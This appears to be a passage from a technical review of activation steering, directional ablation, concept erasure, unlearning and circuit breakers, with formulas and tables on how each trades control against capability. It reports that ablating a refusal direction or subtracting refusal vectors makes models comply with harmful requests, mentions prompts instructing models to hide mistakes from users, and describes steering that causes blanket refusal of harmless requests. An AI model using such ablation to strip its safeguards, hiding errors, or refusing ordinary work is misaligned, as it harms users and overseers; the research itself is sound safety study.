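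### Why deletion has a ceiling

Directional ablation subtracts $(r \cdot h)\,r$ from an activation, so the length of the change is $|r \cdot h|$, which cannot exceed $\|h\|$, whereas an added vector can be any length. If an activation of length 100 has a cosine of 0.2 with the direction, ablation removes a vector of length 20, which turns the activation by about 12° and shortens it by 2%. Repeating the ablation at the same layer has no effect, because the activation no longer has a component along $r$.

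Ablation also adapts to each token. Suppose a feature has a value of 8 on 2% of tokens and 0 on the rest. Cancelling it by addition means adding −8 to every token, which leaves the other 98% at −8. The average squared change is 64. Ablation changes only the 2% of tokens where the feature is present, so its average squared change is 1.28. If damage is proportional to the squared change, ablation does one-fiftieth as much damage as addition.

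This ceiling applies to one direction at one layer. Removing $k$ directions at right angles takes out a squared length of

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} (r_i \cdot h)^2$$

which for random directions averages $k/d$ of the activation's total. With enough directions, nothing remains. Ablating at every layer also removes whatever each block has just written along the direction, so the changes accumulate through the model.

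### Setting a component to zero or to its average

Zero ablation sets a component to zero, which may be an unusual value for it. Suppose the readings along a direction on four ordinary tokens are 9, 10, 10 and 11. Zero ablation changes them by 9, 10, 10 and 11, an average squared change of 100.5. Mean ablation sets them all to their average, 10, which changes them by 1, 0, 0 and 1, an average squared change of 0.5. Both methods erase the same information, since every token ends up with the same reading, but the average squared change is about 200 times as large with zero ablation.

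In general, if the component has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, setting it to a constant $c$ gives an average squared change of

$$\sigma^2 + (\mu - c)^2$$

which is smallest at $c = \mu$. When the mean is already near zero, the choice makes no difference. Mean ablation has a drawback if the aim is to switch a behaviour off, because the average reading may still include some of the behaviour.

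### Removing one direction

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi and colleagues removed a refusal direction from chat models and then measured the models' capability. The table gives accuracy before and after the removal for the largest model they tested in each family.

| Model | MMLU | ARC | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 51.7 → 51.8 | 51.5 → 51.7 | 32.0 → 31.3 | 47.1 → 44.7 |
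| Yi 34B | 74.9 → 73.5 | 64.9 → 65.6 | 65.0 → 65.5 | 55.4 → 51.9 |
| Llama 2 70B | 63.0 → 63.1 | 65.4 → 65.2 | 53.0 → 54.5 | 52.8 → 51.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 79.9 → 79.8 | 71.8 → 71.5 | 91.2 → 90.8 | 61.8 → 59.5 |
| Qwen 72B | 77.2 → 76.5 | 67.6 → 67.2 | 75.5 → 76.3 | 56.4 → 55.0 |

On average, MMLU fell by 0.4 points, ARC did not change and GSM8K rose by 0.3. The GSM8K test has 1,319 problems, so single-model changes of about a point are within sampling error. Raj's added vectors lowered GSM8K by an average of ten points, even at settings he had chosen to limit multiple-choice losses. The two experiments used different models and behaviours, so we can't attribute the gap between them to the type of intervention alone. But Arditi and colleagues compared the two types directly on cross-entropy and concluded that ablation is more surgical than methods that add a vector.

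TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, is the exception. Scores fell in all five models, by 2.1 points on average. The test's categories include misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies, which are close to what chat models refuse to discuss, so part of this drop may come from the intended change in behaviour rather than a loss of capability.

These results are encouraging for arithmetic, but GSM8K problems take only a few steps to solve, so ablation might still do more harm to the much longer reasoning of current models.

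### Removing hundreds of directions

The loss of capability looks very different when researchers try to delete every trace of a property. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) studied BERT, an older model with 768-dimensional activations that predicts words from the text on both sides. They trained a linear classifier to recognise a property such as part of speech, deleted the directions it used, and trained another classifier on what remained. They repeated this until no classifier did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions. The table shows how often the model still identified the right word.

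| Property deleted | Directions | Accuracy, property deleted | Accuracy, random directions deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 94% | 94% |
| Ends of phrases | 22 | 94% | 94% |
| Starts of phrases | 36 | 94% | 94% |
| Named entities | 133 | 83% | 93% |
| Part of speech, broad | 264 | 62% | 90% |
| Part of speech, detailed | 585 | 12% | 56% |
| Grammatical relations | 738 | 7% | 12% |

In these tests, the model could see the word it had to identify, which explains the high starting score. When the word was hidden, accuracy was 57% before any directions were deleted. Deleting 240 part-of-speech directions lowered it to 33%, while deleting 240 random directions lowered it only to 55%.

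Deleting 264 random directions out of 768 lowered accuracy by only four points, even though it removes roughly a third of an activation's squared length, a change about 0.6 times as long as the activation. Deleting the same number of part-of-speech directions lowered accuracy by 32 points. Those directions may hold more of the activation's length than random ones do, so the comparison doesn't completely separate the effect of the change's size from the effect of the content removed.

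Elazar and colleagues gave the deleted property back to the model as an extra input and retrained the final step. Accuracy recovered to 97% for broad part of speech but only to 74% for grammatical relations, which suggests that deleting 738 directions also destroyed information unrelated to that property.

### Erasing a concept with the least change

Repeated deletion removes more than it needs to. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer found in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) that repeated deletion makes random changes to activations, while two newer methods are more targeted. One of these is least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), from Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues' *LEACE* (2023). It uses a theorem that linear classifiers can learn nothing about a concept exactly when every class has the same average activation. Equalising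 two averages requires removing only one direction, and equalising 18 requires removing 17. When Belrose and colleagues erased 18 parts of speech from BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions and left no part-of-speech information that a linear classifier could read, while repeated deletion removed 360 and still left some readable.

The formula is

$$h' = h - W^{+} P\, W\,(h - \mu)$$

where $\mu$ is the average activation. The matrix $W$ rescales activations so that they vary equally in every direction without correlations, $P$ picks out the directions that then distinguish the classes, and $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. Among all edits of the form $Ah + b$ that erase the concept, this one makes the smallest average squared change. Like mean ablation, it preserves the average activation.

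The rescaling helps because other parts of an activation can often predict what the deleted component would have been. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, both with mean 0 and variance 1 and with a correlation of 0.8, and only the first carries the concept. Plain ablation sets the first coordinate to 0, so the average squared change is 1. LEACE replaces it with 0.8 times the second coordinate, which contains no linear information about the concept, so the average squared change is only $1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that plain ablation of a two-class concept is the same as LEACE if activations have uncorrelated coordinates with zero mean and equal variance. Real activations generally lack these properties.

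Even the smallest possible edit can severely degrade a model when it removes information the model needs. Belrose and colleagues erased part of speech from the input to every layer of several language models. In LLaMA 7B, cross-entropy rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, which multiplies perplexity by about 18 if a token averages four bytes. Removing a random subspace of the same size at every layer left cross-entropy at 0.69. Pythia 6.9B reached 3.57 bits per byte, worse than the 2.66 it would have scored by predicting from word frequencies alone.

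A cruder method that erased the same information without preserving the average or allowing for correlations raised LLaMA 7B's cross-entropy to 3.24. The increase from 1.73 to 3.24 was avoidable. The increase from 0.69 to 1.73 may mostly reflect how much the model depends on part of speech, though LEACE probably also does some unnecessary damage.

Erasing a concept can also harm an ability correlated with it. When Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's representations of short biographies, accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) describes SPLINCE, a successor to their method that preserves the covariance between activations and a chosen task label. This can protect a known task like predicting professions, but no single label covers general capability.

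### Pushing a topic's activations away

Erasure methods remove information from every text. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, wanted a model to lose hazardous knowledge and keep the rest. Their benchmark consists of 3,668 multiple-choice questions that serve as a proxy for such knowledge in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. Their method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), trains the model's weights to minimise

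$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\|h' - c\,u\|^2 + \rho\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\|h' - h\|^2$$

where $h$ is the original activation at one layer and $h'$ the new one. The first term, the forget loss, pulls activations on hazardous text towards a fixed random direction $u$, with the coefficient $c$ setting the target length. The second, the retain loss, keeps activations on ordinary text close to their original values, and $\rho$ sets its weight.

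*On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (Dang, Pham and colleagues, 2024) found that raising $c$ made accuracy on the hazardous questions fall faster and further, but also significantly lowered MMLU scores. Activations on hazardous text aligned almost perfectly with $u$. Later layers then receive nearly the same input for any hazardous text, much as they do under extremely strong steering, and the model becomes less confident and gives wrong or nonsensical answers.

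The raw value of $c$ is no easier to interpret than $\alpha$. Li and colleagues used 6.5 for Zephyr 7B and 300 for two larger models. With $c = 6.5$, Dang and colleagues found that RMU worked at layers 3 to 10 of Zephyr and failed at layers 11 to 31, where activations were already longer than 6.5. Their variant, Adaptive RMU, sets the target's length to a multiple of each original activation's length, usually 5 in their experiments. If the target is at right angles to the original activation, the change is about 5.1 times as long as that activation, far beyond the strengths at which steering leaves a model usable.

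| Zephyr 7B | Hazardous biology | Hazardous cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 63.7% | 43.5% | 58.1% |
| RMU | 28.8% | 28.8% | 56.8% |
| Adaptive RMU | 23.7% | 26.5% | 55.0% |

Guessing gives 25%, so both methods removed nearly all measurable hazardous knowledge. They lowered MMLU by only one to three points because the very large change to the representations happens mainly on hazardous text.

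However, the relative size of that change does not determine how much general capability the model loses. Dang and colleagues applied Adaptive RMU with the same multiple at different layers of Mistral 7B, which scored 58.7% on MMLU before editing. The score fell to 55.7% after an edit at layer 7, 47.3% at layer 8, 35.1% at layer 11 and 54.5% at layer 12. All four edits lowered accuracy on hazardous biology questions from 67.3% to between 24% and 32%. Some of the variation in MMLU may be chance differences between training runs, but the gap of nearly 20 points between layers 11 and 12 suggests that the edit can affect ordinary text to very different degrees.

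### What a retain loss can't protect

The retain loss is the average squared change in activations on ordinary text, which is roughly what determines damage under the quadratic law. Keeping it small should therefore keep the damage small, at least on text like the retain set. Li and colleagues used Wikipedia articles as the retain set, which leave out many kinds of text.

Their breakdown by subject comes from an earlier version of the method, which pushed activations in a direction meant to represent a novice's knowledge instead of a random one. Yi 34B's overall MMLU score fell only from 72.9% to 69.0%, but its virology score fell from 56.6% to 27.7% and its computer security score from 84% to 46%. College biology fell only from 88.2% to 81.9%. The overall score can hide large losses in single subjects because MMLU has 57 of them, and losing 29 points in one lowers an equally weighted average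 by only half a point.

Li and colleagues also used RMU to remove school subjects instead of hazardous knowledge. Removing law from Zephyr lowered its accuracy on the targeted law questions from 56.7% to 27.8%, but also lowered its accuracy on jurisprudence, which it was supposed to keep, from 71.3% to 37.0%. Removing economics had a smaller side effect, lowering accuracy on econometrics from 45.6% to 41.2%.

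Performance on neighbouring subjects probably drops because their text shares features with the hazardous text. Suppose an edit moves hazardous text by a relative dose of 5, leaves unrelated text alone, and moves other text in proportion to the features it shares with the hazardous text. A passage that shares a fifth of those features moves by a dose of 1, which is already a strong intervention. This leakage grows in proportion to $c$, which may be why MMLU scores fall as $c$ rises.

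As a remedy, Dang and colleagues put related but harmless text in the retain set, using general biology papers and ordinary programming material, but Adaptive RMU then mostly stopped working. After an edit at layer 7, accuracy on hazardous biology was 62.6%, barely below the original 63.7%. An edit at layer 6 removed the hazardous knowledge, but MMLU fell to 30.1%, close to guessing. The hazardous and harmless texts shared much of their vocabulary, and probably many features, so the two losses pulled similar activations in opposite directions.

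Feature entanglement is also an obstacle to training. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) argues that existing methods push activations without regard to features, and that removing knowledge that overlaps with useful knowledge requires more selective changes. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) proposes clamping sparse-autoencoder features only when a condition holds.

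### Circuit breakers

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, adapted the same idea to harmful answers. Their training makes the activations behind such an answer point somewhere else, so that the model can't continue it. Instead of a random target, they minimise

$$\max\left(0,\ \cos(h, h')\right)$$

on harmful text, where $h$ is the original activation and $h'$ the new one. This reaches zero once the two are at right angles, so training has no reason to turn the activation further. The loss therefore has a ceiling on direction, though not on length, and there is no coefficient like $c$ to tune. A retain loss protects ordinary conversations and harmless requests that merely sound dangerous. Training begins with all the weight on the harmful text and shifts gradually until the two losses count equally.

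| | Conversation score (MT-Bench) | Average of standard benchmarks | Harmful compliance under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 7.60 | 65.4 | 76.7% |
| with circuit breakers | 7.53 | 65.4 | 9.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.05 | 68.8 | 38.1% |
| with circuit breakers | 8.00 | 68.3 | 3.8% |

Rotating a representation by 90 degrees is a more drastic change than any made by ordinary steering, yet benchmark scores fell by at most half a point. As with RMU, the change mainly affects text that rarely appears in the benchmarks. These average scores can't rule out larger losses on harmless questions that resemble the harmful examples.

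The choice of retain text matters here too. For Llama 3, which already refused most harmful requests, Zou and colleagues added examples of refusals to the retain set. This helped the model keep both its ability to refuse and its general capability. They also released Cygnet, a version of Llama 3 that combines circuit breakers with other training methods. Cygnet scores higher than the original on both capability measures, at 8.21 and 71.9, but because of the other methods, this isn't evidence that circuit breakers themselves raise capability.

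### Does the type or the size of the change predict the cost?

For small changes, the quadratic law suggests a single formula for all these interventions. If $\Delta(x)$ is the change to the activation on text $x$, and the matrix $C$ describes how sensitive the model's predictions are to each direction, then

$$\text{damage} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_x\left[\Delta(x)^\top C\,\Delta(x)\right]$$

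with the average taken over ordinary text. The type of intervention matters because it determines $\Delta(x)$. Addition makes the same change everywhere. Ablation makes a change that depends on how much of the direction is present, and a learned edit with a good retain loss makes almost none on most text. This also fits the earlier finding that steering vectors, LoRA updates and direct weight edits trace similar curves when researchers increase their strength.

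The size of a change to the activations is a poor predictor of capability loss because $C$ varies widely between directions. Erasing 17 part-of-speech directions at every layer ruined LLaMA 7B, while erasing 17 random directions had no measurable effect. The size of the change on the *target* text is an even worse predictor, as RMU and circuit breakers show. A large coefficient can damage general capability mainly because it also changes the activations on other text. How much it changes them depends on the layer, the retain set and how closely the topics are related.

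The formula is an approximation for small changes, and strong edits on hazardous text are far too large for it to be accurate. Its result also depends on what counts as ordinary text. An edit that lowers the model's MMLU score by a point or two may matter little to the average user but could make the model nearly useless to a virologist.

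## Can control be made stronger without losing capability?

Several remedies let researchers steer a model more strongly before it loses capability, but none lets them steer without limit. The most effective is to intervene only on tokens that show the unwanted behaviour, which can preserve general capability almost completely. Strong steering still harms capability on the text where the intervention acts.

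The quadratic law suggests why. The damage to ordinary text is roughly

$$\text{damage} \approx q\,k\,\alpha^2$$

where $q$ is the share of tokens that the intervention changes and $k$ is the harm done by a push of length 1 in the chosen direction. Selective steering lowers $q$, a cleaner vector lowers $k$, and a helpful prompt lowers the $\alpha$ needed for a given change in behaviour. Cutting $k$ to a quarter lets a researcher double $\alpha$ at the same cost, but beyond that point the damage climbs as before. So these remedies move the point at which the loss becomes serious. Only $q = 0$ removes it, which is possible for text that needs no steering but not for text that does.

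Remedies also have to be compared at equal control, since a method that simply steers less will look gentler. Few experiments allow this.

### Steering only the tokens that need it

A fixed steering vector shifts the activations at every token, including tokens unrelated to the target behaviour. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* compares this with two selective methods. In its experiments, a malicious system prompt instructed the model to hide its mistakes from users or to be dismissive towards people in distress, and the researchers tried to steer it back to honesty or compassion.

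They trained a linear classifier to separate good answers from bad ones, which gave them a direction $\hat v$ of length 1 and a boundary $m$. Each token has a reading $\rho = h \cdot \hat v$, and the three methods use it differently:

- Steer-With-Fixed-Coefficient ignores the reading and adds $\alpha v$ to every token, where $v$ is as long as the gap between the average good and bad answers.
- Steer-to-Target-Projection acts only if $\rho < m$. It adds $(s - \rho)\,\hat v$, which puts every such token at the same target reading $s$.
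- Steer-to-Mirror-Projection also acts only if $\rho < m$, but adds $2\alpha(m - \rho)\,\hat v$. With $\alpha = 1$ this reflects the token across the boundary, and larger values carry it further.

For each method, the experimenters chose the layer and strength that best restored the behaviour while keeping coherence at or above roughly 90% of normal. The table shows results for Llama 3.3 70B. A judge model scored behaviour and coherence from 0 to 100. The MMLU columns give the change from an unsteered score of 82.2%.

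| | Honesty | Coherence | MMLU | Compassion | Coherence | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good prompt, no steering | 93 | 95 | | 81 | 94 | |
| Malicious prompt, no steering | 24 | 94 | | 25 | 88 | |
| Fixed coefficient | 75 | 89 | −13 | 78 | 87 | −7 |
| Target projection | 77 | 87 | −16 | 75 | 91 | −4 |
| Mirror projection | 62 | 89 | −3 | 71 | 95 | 0 |

The 16-point loss shows how a selective method can fail. On Llama, neutral tokens such as those in MMLU questions have readings around or below the honesty boundary, so the target method treated many of them as dishonest. It also pushed them a long way, because the target lay 36 standard deviations beyond the average honest answer. (Those are standard deviations of whole-answer averages, which vary less than single tokens do.)

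The mirror method moves such borderline tokens much less. Suppose the boundary is at 0, the target is at 10, and the mirror method uses $\alpha = 4$, as it did for honesty. A token at −0.1 moves by 10.1 under the target method and by 0.8 under the mirror method. If damage grows with the square of the push, the target method does about 160 times as much damage at this token. A token at −2, which is more clearly dishonest, moves by 12 under the target method and by 16 under the mirror method. The mirror method therefore pushes hardest on the tokens that most clearly need steering.

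But the mirror method also restored less honesty, 62 against 75 and 77, and it was already at the highest strength tested, so how much capability it would lose in reaching 77 is unknown. The compassion results have the same problem to a lesser degree, since compassion falls each time MMLU loss does.

Two other comparisons are fairer. On Qwen3.6-27B, the target and mirror methods restored more compassion than the fixed vector (77 and 78, against 71) and stayed within about 2.5 points of the unsteered MMLU score, while the fixed vector lowered it. When the malicious prompt told Llama to be abusive, the fixed and target methods restored almost the same amount of civility (85 and 83). In a test of general instruction-following, a judge compared the steered model's answers with the unsteered model's, so a 50% win rate means no loss. The target method's win rate was between 44% and 51% at every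 strength, while the fixed vector's was 6% at the strength that had restored civility. The experimenters measured civility and instruction-following at slightly different layers, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

Much of the general capability loss from ordinary steering is therefore unnecessary, but selective steering can still do harm. The capability tests mainly measure how often a selective method acts by mistake, because they use ordinary questions on which a perfect method would never act. In the conversations that did need steering towards honesty, all three methods lowered coherence by about the same amount, from 95 to between 87 and 89.

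Selective steering did help in longer conversations. Over ten turns of steering towards compassion, the share of repeated four-word sequences within each of Llama's answers rose from about 4% to 18% with the fixed vector but stayed stable with the mirror method. Checking each token's reading also adds almost no time, since the time per token differed by only about 1% between steered and unsteered runs.

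### Stopping at the edge of normal activations

Another approach lets every token move, but only as far as activations normally go. It directly addresses the explanation that steering fails by producing off-distribution activations. Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *In-Distribution Steering*, collected activations at the end of prompts on which the model showed the target behaviour. They kept the directions that account for 40% of the variation and measured the distance of an activation $x$ from the centre $\mu$ of this group as

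$$d(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)}$$

where $\Sigma$ describes how widely the group varies in each direction. Each token then gets the largest $\alpha$ that keeps its distance within the range covering 95% of the group. If no value of $\alpha$ brings a token into that range, the method uses the one that comes closest. It steers only at layers where the vector separates the two kinds of prompt well.

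In one dimension, suppose the target group has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, so the limit is about 14. A token at 4 moves up by 10, and a token at 12 moves up by 2. A token at 15, already past the limit, moves back by 1.

The open-ended tests covered hallucination, preference for short-term rewards, and refusal, in six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Control is the share of unwanted answers that steering corrected, or, when negative, the share of wanted answers that it spoiled. The other adaptive method, MERA, sets its strength from the output of a linear classifier but has no limit based on normal activations. These are averages over the six models:

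| | Control, all three tasks | Perplexity | Control, refusal only | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-Distribution Steering | 0.55 | 4.7 | 0.86 | 5.8 |
| CAA, strength 1 | 0.32 | 4.3 | 0.84 | 5.1 |
| CAA, strength 1.5 | 0.27 | 4.6 | 0.66 | 5.9 |
| MERA | 0.18 | 7.7 | −0.22 | 14.5 |

Over all three tasks, In-Distribution Steering achieved far more control than CAA, with slightly higher perplexity. Raising CAA's strength from 1 to 1.5 reduced its control, so adapting the strength to each token evidently provides control that a larger fixed strength does not.

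In-Distribution Steering loses its advantage on the refusal task, which comes closest to a comparison at equal control. CAA at strength 1 corrected nearly as many answers there and had lower perplexity. The main benefit of In-Distribution Steering may therefore be that it finds a workable strength for each task without a search, rather than that it does less damage for the same effect.

MERA's collapse fits the idea that steering without a limit on its strength pushes activations out of their normal range. On Gemma 2 2B, its average strength on the refusal task was more than twice that of In-Distribution Steering, and one printed answer breaks down into repeating the word "here". But Vogels and colleagues calibrated MERA on spam detection, which may have been a poor guide to the right strength for writing text.

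The limit is also rough because it ignores the directions that account for the other 60% of the variation, so a steered activation could become very unusual without crossing it. When Vogels and colleagues loosened the limit on Gemma 2 2B, control improved slightly, so choosing the limit is another trade-off between safety margin and effect. They used MMLU only as a task for steering the model towards correct answers, so the effect of their method on unrelated knowledge is unknown.

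### Steering less often

Skipping tokens at random is a cruder way to reduce $q$. In *A Coin Flip Per Token*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) steered each token with probability $p$. They used sparse-autoencoder features to make Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B less toxic, more fearful or sadder.

On Llama, steering half of the tokens kept over 95% of the reduction in toxicity. Steering emotions required more tokens, with 70% giving over 75% of the full effect. Emotion steering was also more sensitive to the share of tokens on Gemma, where going from 90% to 50% shrank the reduction in toxicity only from 0.263 to 0.237 but cut the gain in fear from 0.251 to 0.108. In the toxicity test, perplexity and repetition both rose with the share of steered tokens.

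Skipping tokens may not be better than steering all of them more gently. Steering a share $p$ of tokens at strength $\alpha$ gives an average push of $p\alpha$ and an average squared push of $p\alpha^2$. Steering every token at strength $p\alpha$ gives the same average push but an average squared push of $p^2\alpha^2$. Under the quadratic law, random skipping with $p = 0.5$ should therefore do twice the damage of gentle steering everywhere. Skipping could still be better if the unsteered tokens help the model recover, or if a weak push has no effect.

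Eshraghi and colleagues didn't run this comparison. They chose a strength just below the point where the text became incoherent when every token was steered, and kept it fixed as they lowered $p$. At that strength the reduction in toxicity had probably levelled off, so almost any weakening would have preserved fluency with little loss of control. When they searched for the best strength at each $p$, it rose as $p$ fell. They say that steering more often and steering more strongly can substitute for each other in reaching the same behaviour, which suggests that skipping tokens mostly moves the model along the same trade-off.

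All these runs used three safeguards. The first rescales each steered activation to its original length, the second clamps the activation's component along the steering direction to a fixed range, and the third penalizes repeated words when the model chooses its next token. On part of the Gemma toxicity test, the three together lowered perplexity from about 82 to 30 and cut repetition to roughly a third.

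Eshraghi and colleagues switched the three on and off together, so it is unclear which one helped. Experiments that varied length and angle separately give little reason to think the rescaling helped. The repetition penalty reduces repetition directly, whether or not the activations have improved. Even with all three on, a printed sample with half the tokens steered towards fear contains the broken sentence "I have no idea what the current state of my own health".

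Which tokens a method skips also matters. In the honesty tests on Llama 3.3 70B, steering only the answer tokens, and not the malicious prompt tokens, lowered the fixed vector's honesty score from 75 to 38 and improved coherence by just two points.

An older method decides when to steer by checking whether steering would still make a difference. Scalena, Sarti and Nissim (2024), in *Multi-property Steering of Large Language Models with Dynamic Activation Composition*, computed the next-token distribution at every step both without steering ($p_i$) and with strong steering ($p_i^{\Delta}$), keeping only the likeliest tokens. They then set the strength for that step to

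$$\alpha_i = \min\left(\mathrm{KL}(p_i \,\|\, p_i^{\Delta}),\; 2\right)$$

If the two distributions agree, the divergence is near zero and the method stops pushing.

This works because a model's own words act as a prompt for the rest of its answer. When the researchers steered Mistral 7B towards Italian, the strength dropped as soon as the model had written a few complete Italian words. Steering fails if it stops too early. When the model was asked in English to name two types of desert biomes and was steered only at the first token, it began with "Due", the Italian for "two", but continued in English with "Due to the arid climate". Constant steering at a strength of 4 produced nonsense made of Italian words.

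When Scalena and colleagues steered a model toward both a particular language and informal or unsafe answers, the dynamic method usually gave the best balance of control and fluency. They tested only one model and measured the damage only by perplexity. The method may also help less with behaviours that, unlike a language, don't tend to continue on their own once started.

### Choosing better training examples

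COAST and SPLIT use optimisation to find a less damaging intervention. A simpler way to lower $k$ is to build the vector from better examples. *Genesis Steering* compares refusal vectors from seven safety datasets in Tülu 3 8B, an open model whose fine-tuning data are public. Each vector is the difference in mean activation between 128 refusals and 128 helpful answers. The researchers scaled all the vectors to the same length and added them at the same layer, so the interventions differed only in direction.

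The table shows results for 100 prompts of each kind. Each cell gives the percentage of answers with the intended behaviour, then the percentage of degenerate answers, which repeat themselves or end in a loop. An answer can count toward both percentages, for example if it refuses over and over.

| Source of examples | Refusing ordinary requests, dose 6 | Refusing harmless requests that look harmful, dose 8 | Complying with harmful requests, dose −8 |
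|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix | 99 / 39 | 100 / 93 | 88 / 18 |
| WildJailbreak | 95 / 6 | 100 / 65 | 90 / 50 |
| CoCoNot | 83 / 1 | 100 / 21 | 81 / 24 |
| CoCoNot, held-out part | 86 / 2 | 100 / 47 | 79 / 29 |
| Do-Not-Answer | 94 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 38 / 8 |
| HH-RLHF | 93 / 4 | 100 / 1 | 87 / 13 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 89 / 2 | 99 / 61 | 72 / 3 |

In the middle column, all seven vectors produce refusals almost every time, but the share of degenerate answers ranges from 0% to 93%. That range exaggerates the practical difference, because a dose of 4 already gave at least 99% refusals with no degenerate answers for every dataset. The other columns give a more useful comparison. The HH-RLHF and WildJailbreak vectors remove refusal almost equally well, but 13% of answers are degenerate with HH-RLHF and 50% with WildJailbreak.

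A vector can also work well when added but poorly when subtracted. Adding the Do-Not-Answer vector increases refusals with no visible damage, but subtracting it makes the model comply with only 38% of harmful requests. The right examples for building a vector therefore depend on its intended use.

The quality of the examples seems to matter more than whether the model has been trained on them. The method is based on the idea that a model's own fine-tuning data should give the best vectors. The first three datasets in the table come from Tülu's training mixture, and they steered Tülu better on average than the other four. But they had a similar advantage in Llama 3.1 8B, whose developers are not known to have used any of them.

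These runs also included a random direction of the same length. At a dose of 8, it made 5% of answers to ordinary requests degenerate, while a vector built from all seven datasets made 81% degenerate. This agrees with the similar comparison in GPT-2 and counts against the simplest off-distribution explanation of why steering does harm. But the researchers tried only one random direction, and some of the repetition may come from the target behaviour, since a model that refuses every request has little else to write.

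More data should help up to a point. If the differences from individual pairs vary around the true vector with a total variance of $s^2$, averaging $N$ pairs leaves noise with an expected squared length of $s^2/N$. Suppose the true vector has length 1 and $s^2 = 20$. With 20 pairs, the noise is as long as the true vector, so half of the push's squared length is wasted on noise. With 200 pairs, the wasted share falls to about a tenth.

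*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), a study of 50 behaviours, found that larger training sets allow more aggressive steering, but in Tülu, 128 examples of each kind seem to be enough. Steering with each of ten random subsets of this size flipped between 95% and 98% of prompts at some dose without degeneration, compared with 97% for the full collection of several thousand examples. At high doses, the full collection produced many more degenerate answers than HH-RLHF alone, so adding data does not make up for a poor mix.

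### Preparing the model during training

If later layers process steered activations poorly because they never learned to handle them, training on those activations should help. In *Steering Without Side Effects*, Stickland and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B with a steering vector active, so that its next-token predictions on harmless requests would match those of the original, unsteered model. With the vector applied, the trained model resisted more jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past its refusals) than the original model did, and was almost as helpful on ordinary requests.

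This fits the off-distribution explanation but doesn't prove it. The training could make the later layers better at processing steered activations in general. It could also make them stop responding to this particular vector whenever a request looks harmless, which would be a learned form of selective steering. Testing the trained model with a different vector of the same length would help distinguish these possibilities. Either way, the method requires retraining the model, and avoiding that is one of the attractions of steering.

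Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Vectors*, steer only during training. They wanted to fine-tune a model on data that would also teach it a bad trait, such as sycophancy, without the model acquiring that trait. To do this, they added the vector for the bad trait during fine-tuning and removed it afterward. Because the vector already supplies the trait, fine-tuning pushes the weights less in that direction. The resulting model showed less of the trait than one fine-tuned without the vector. They report that this preserved MMLU accuracy better than steering the finished model away from the trait.

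Since no vector is active when people use the model, the vector can't dilute or distort its activations then. Any remaining loss of capability comes from what the model learned while the vector was active. The method can stop a model from picking up a trait during fine-tuning, but a developer can't use it to adjust a finished model from one conversation to the next.

### Letting a prompt do part of the work

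The remaining way to reduce damage is to need less steering. Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, steered the topic, sentiment and readability of summaries. Strong steering led to repetition and invented facts, while prompting preserved the summaries' quality but changed these attributes less. Combining moderate steering with a prompt gave the best balance between control and quality.

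Combining a prompt with steering works so well because their effects add up in the log-odds of a behaviour, as Bigelow and colleagues found. Suppose a behaviour starts at log-odds of 0, the developer wants 4, and each unit of steering strength adds 1. Steering alone needs $\alpha = 4$. If a prompt adds 2, steering needs only $\alpha = 2$, and the damage, which grows with the square of $\alpha$, falls to a quarter. A prompt also helped Auto Steer on Llama 3.1 8B.

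Combining a prompt with a steering vector is worthwhile only if the prompt produces some of the desired behavior but not all of it. The SteerScope results suggest that adding a vector when a prompt is enough by itself would mostly add damage. When a malicious prompt is the problem, as in the honesty tests, the vector has to overcome the prompt's contribution to the log-odds, which requires stronger steering.

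## What does the trade-off mean for using steering to make models safer?

A vector strong enough to make a model almost certain to refuse harmful requests will usually make it refuse many harmless ones too, while a weaker vector can fail when someone writes a prompt to defeat it. Moderate steering has uses, but a steered model can keep its test scores and still be unsafe. In recent experiments, steering changed a model's political answers, made it more sycophantic or made it easier to attack, often with little change in its scores on knowledge and reasoning tests.

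The log-odds rule, under which the effects of prompts and steering add, can be used to show how the conflict arises. Suppose the log-odds that a model refuses are 2 for a typical harmful request and −5 for a typical harmless one, and each unit of steering strength adds 1 to both. The last column is based on the assumption that lost capability grows with the square of the strength.

| Harmful requests refused | Strength needed | Harmless requests refused | Capability lost (99% row = 1) |
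|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | 0 | 0.7% | 0 |
| 99% | 2.6 | 8% | 1 |
| 99.9% | 4.9 | 48% | 3.6 |
| 99.9%, against a prompt that lowers the log-odds by 4 | 8.9 | 98% | 11.8 |

The model in the bottom row may still write fluent English, but it is useless. Real vectors can have much the same effect. The seven refusal vectors for Tülu 3 8B made it refuse most ordinary requests. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of side effects, left out steering towards refusal because earlier work had shown that it ends in blanket refusal. Wolf and colleagues' bounds describe the extreme case, where any prompt gets a good answer and accuracy on unrelated questions falls to the level of guessing.

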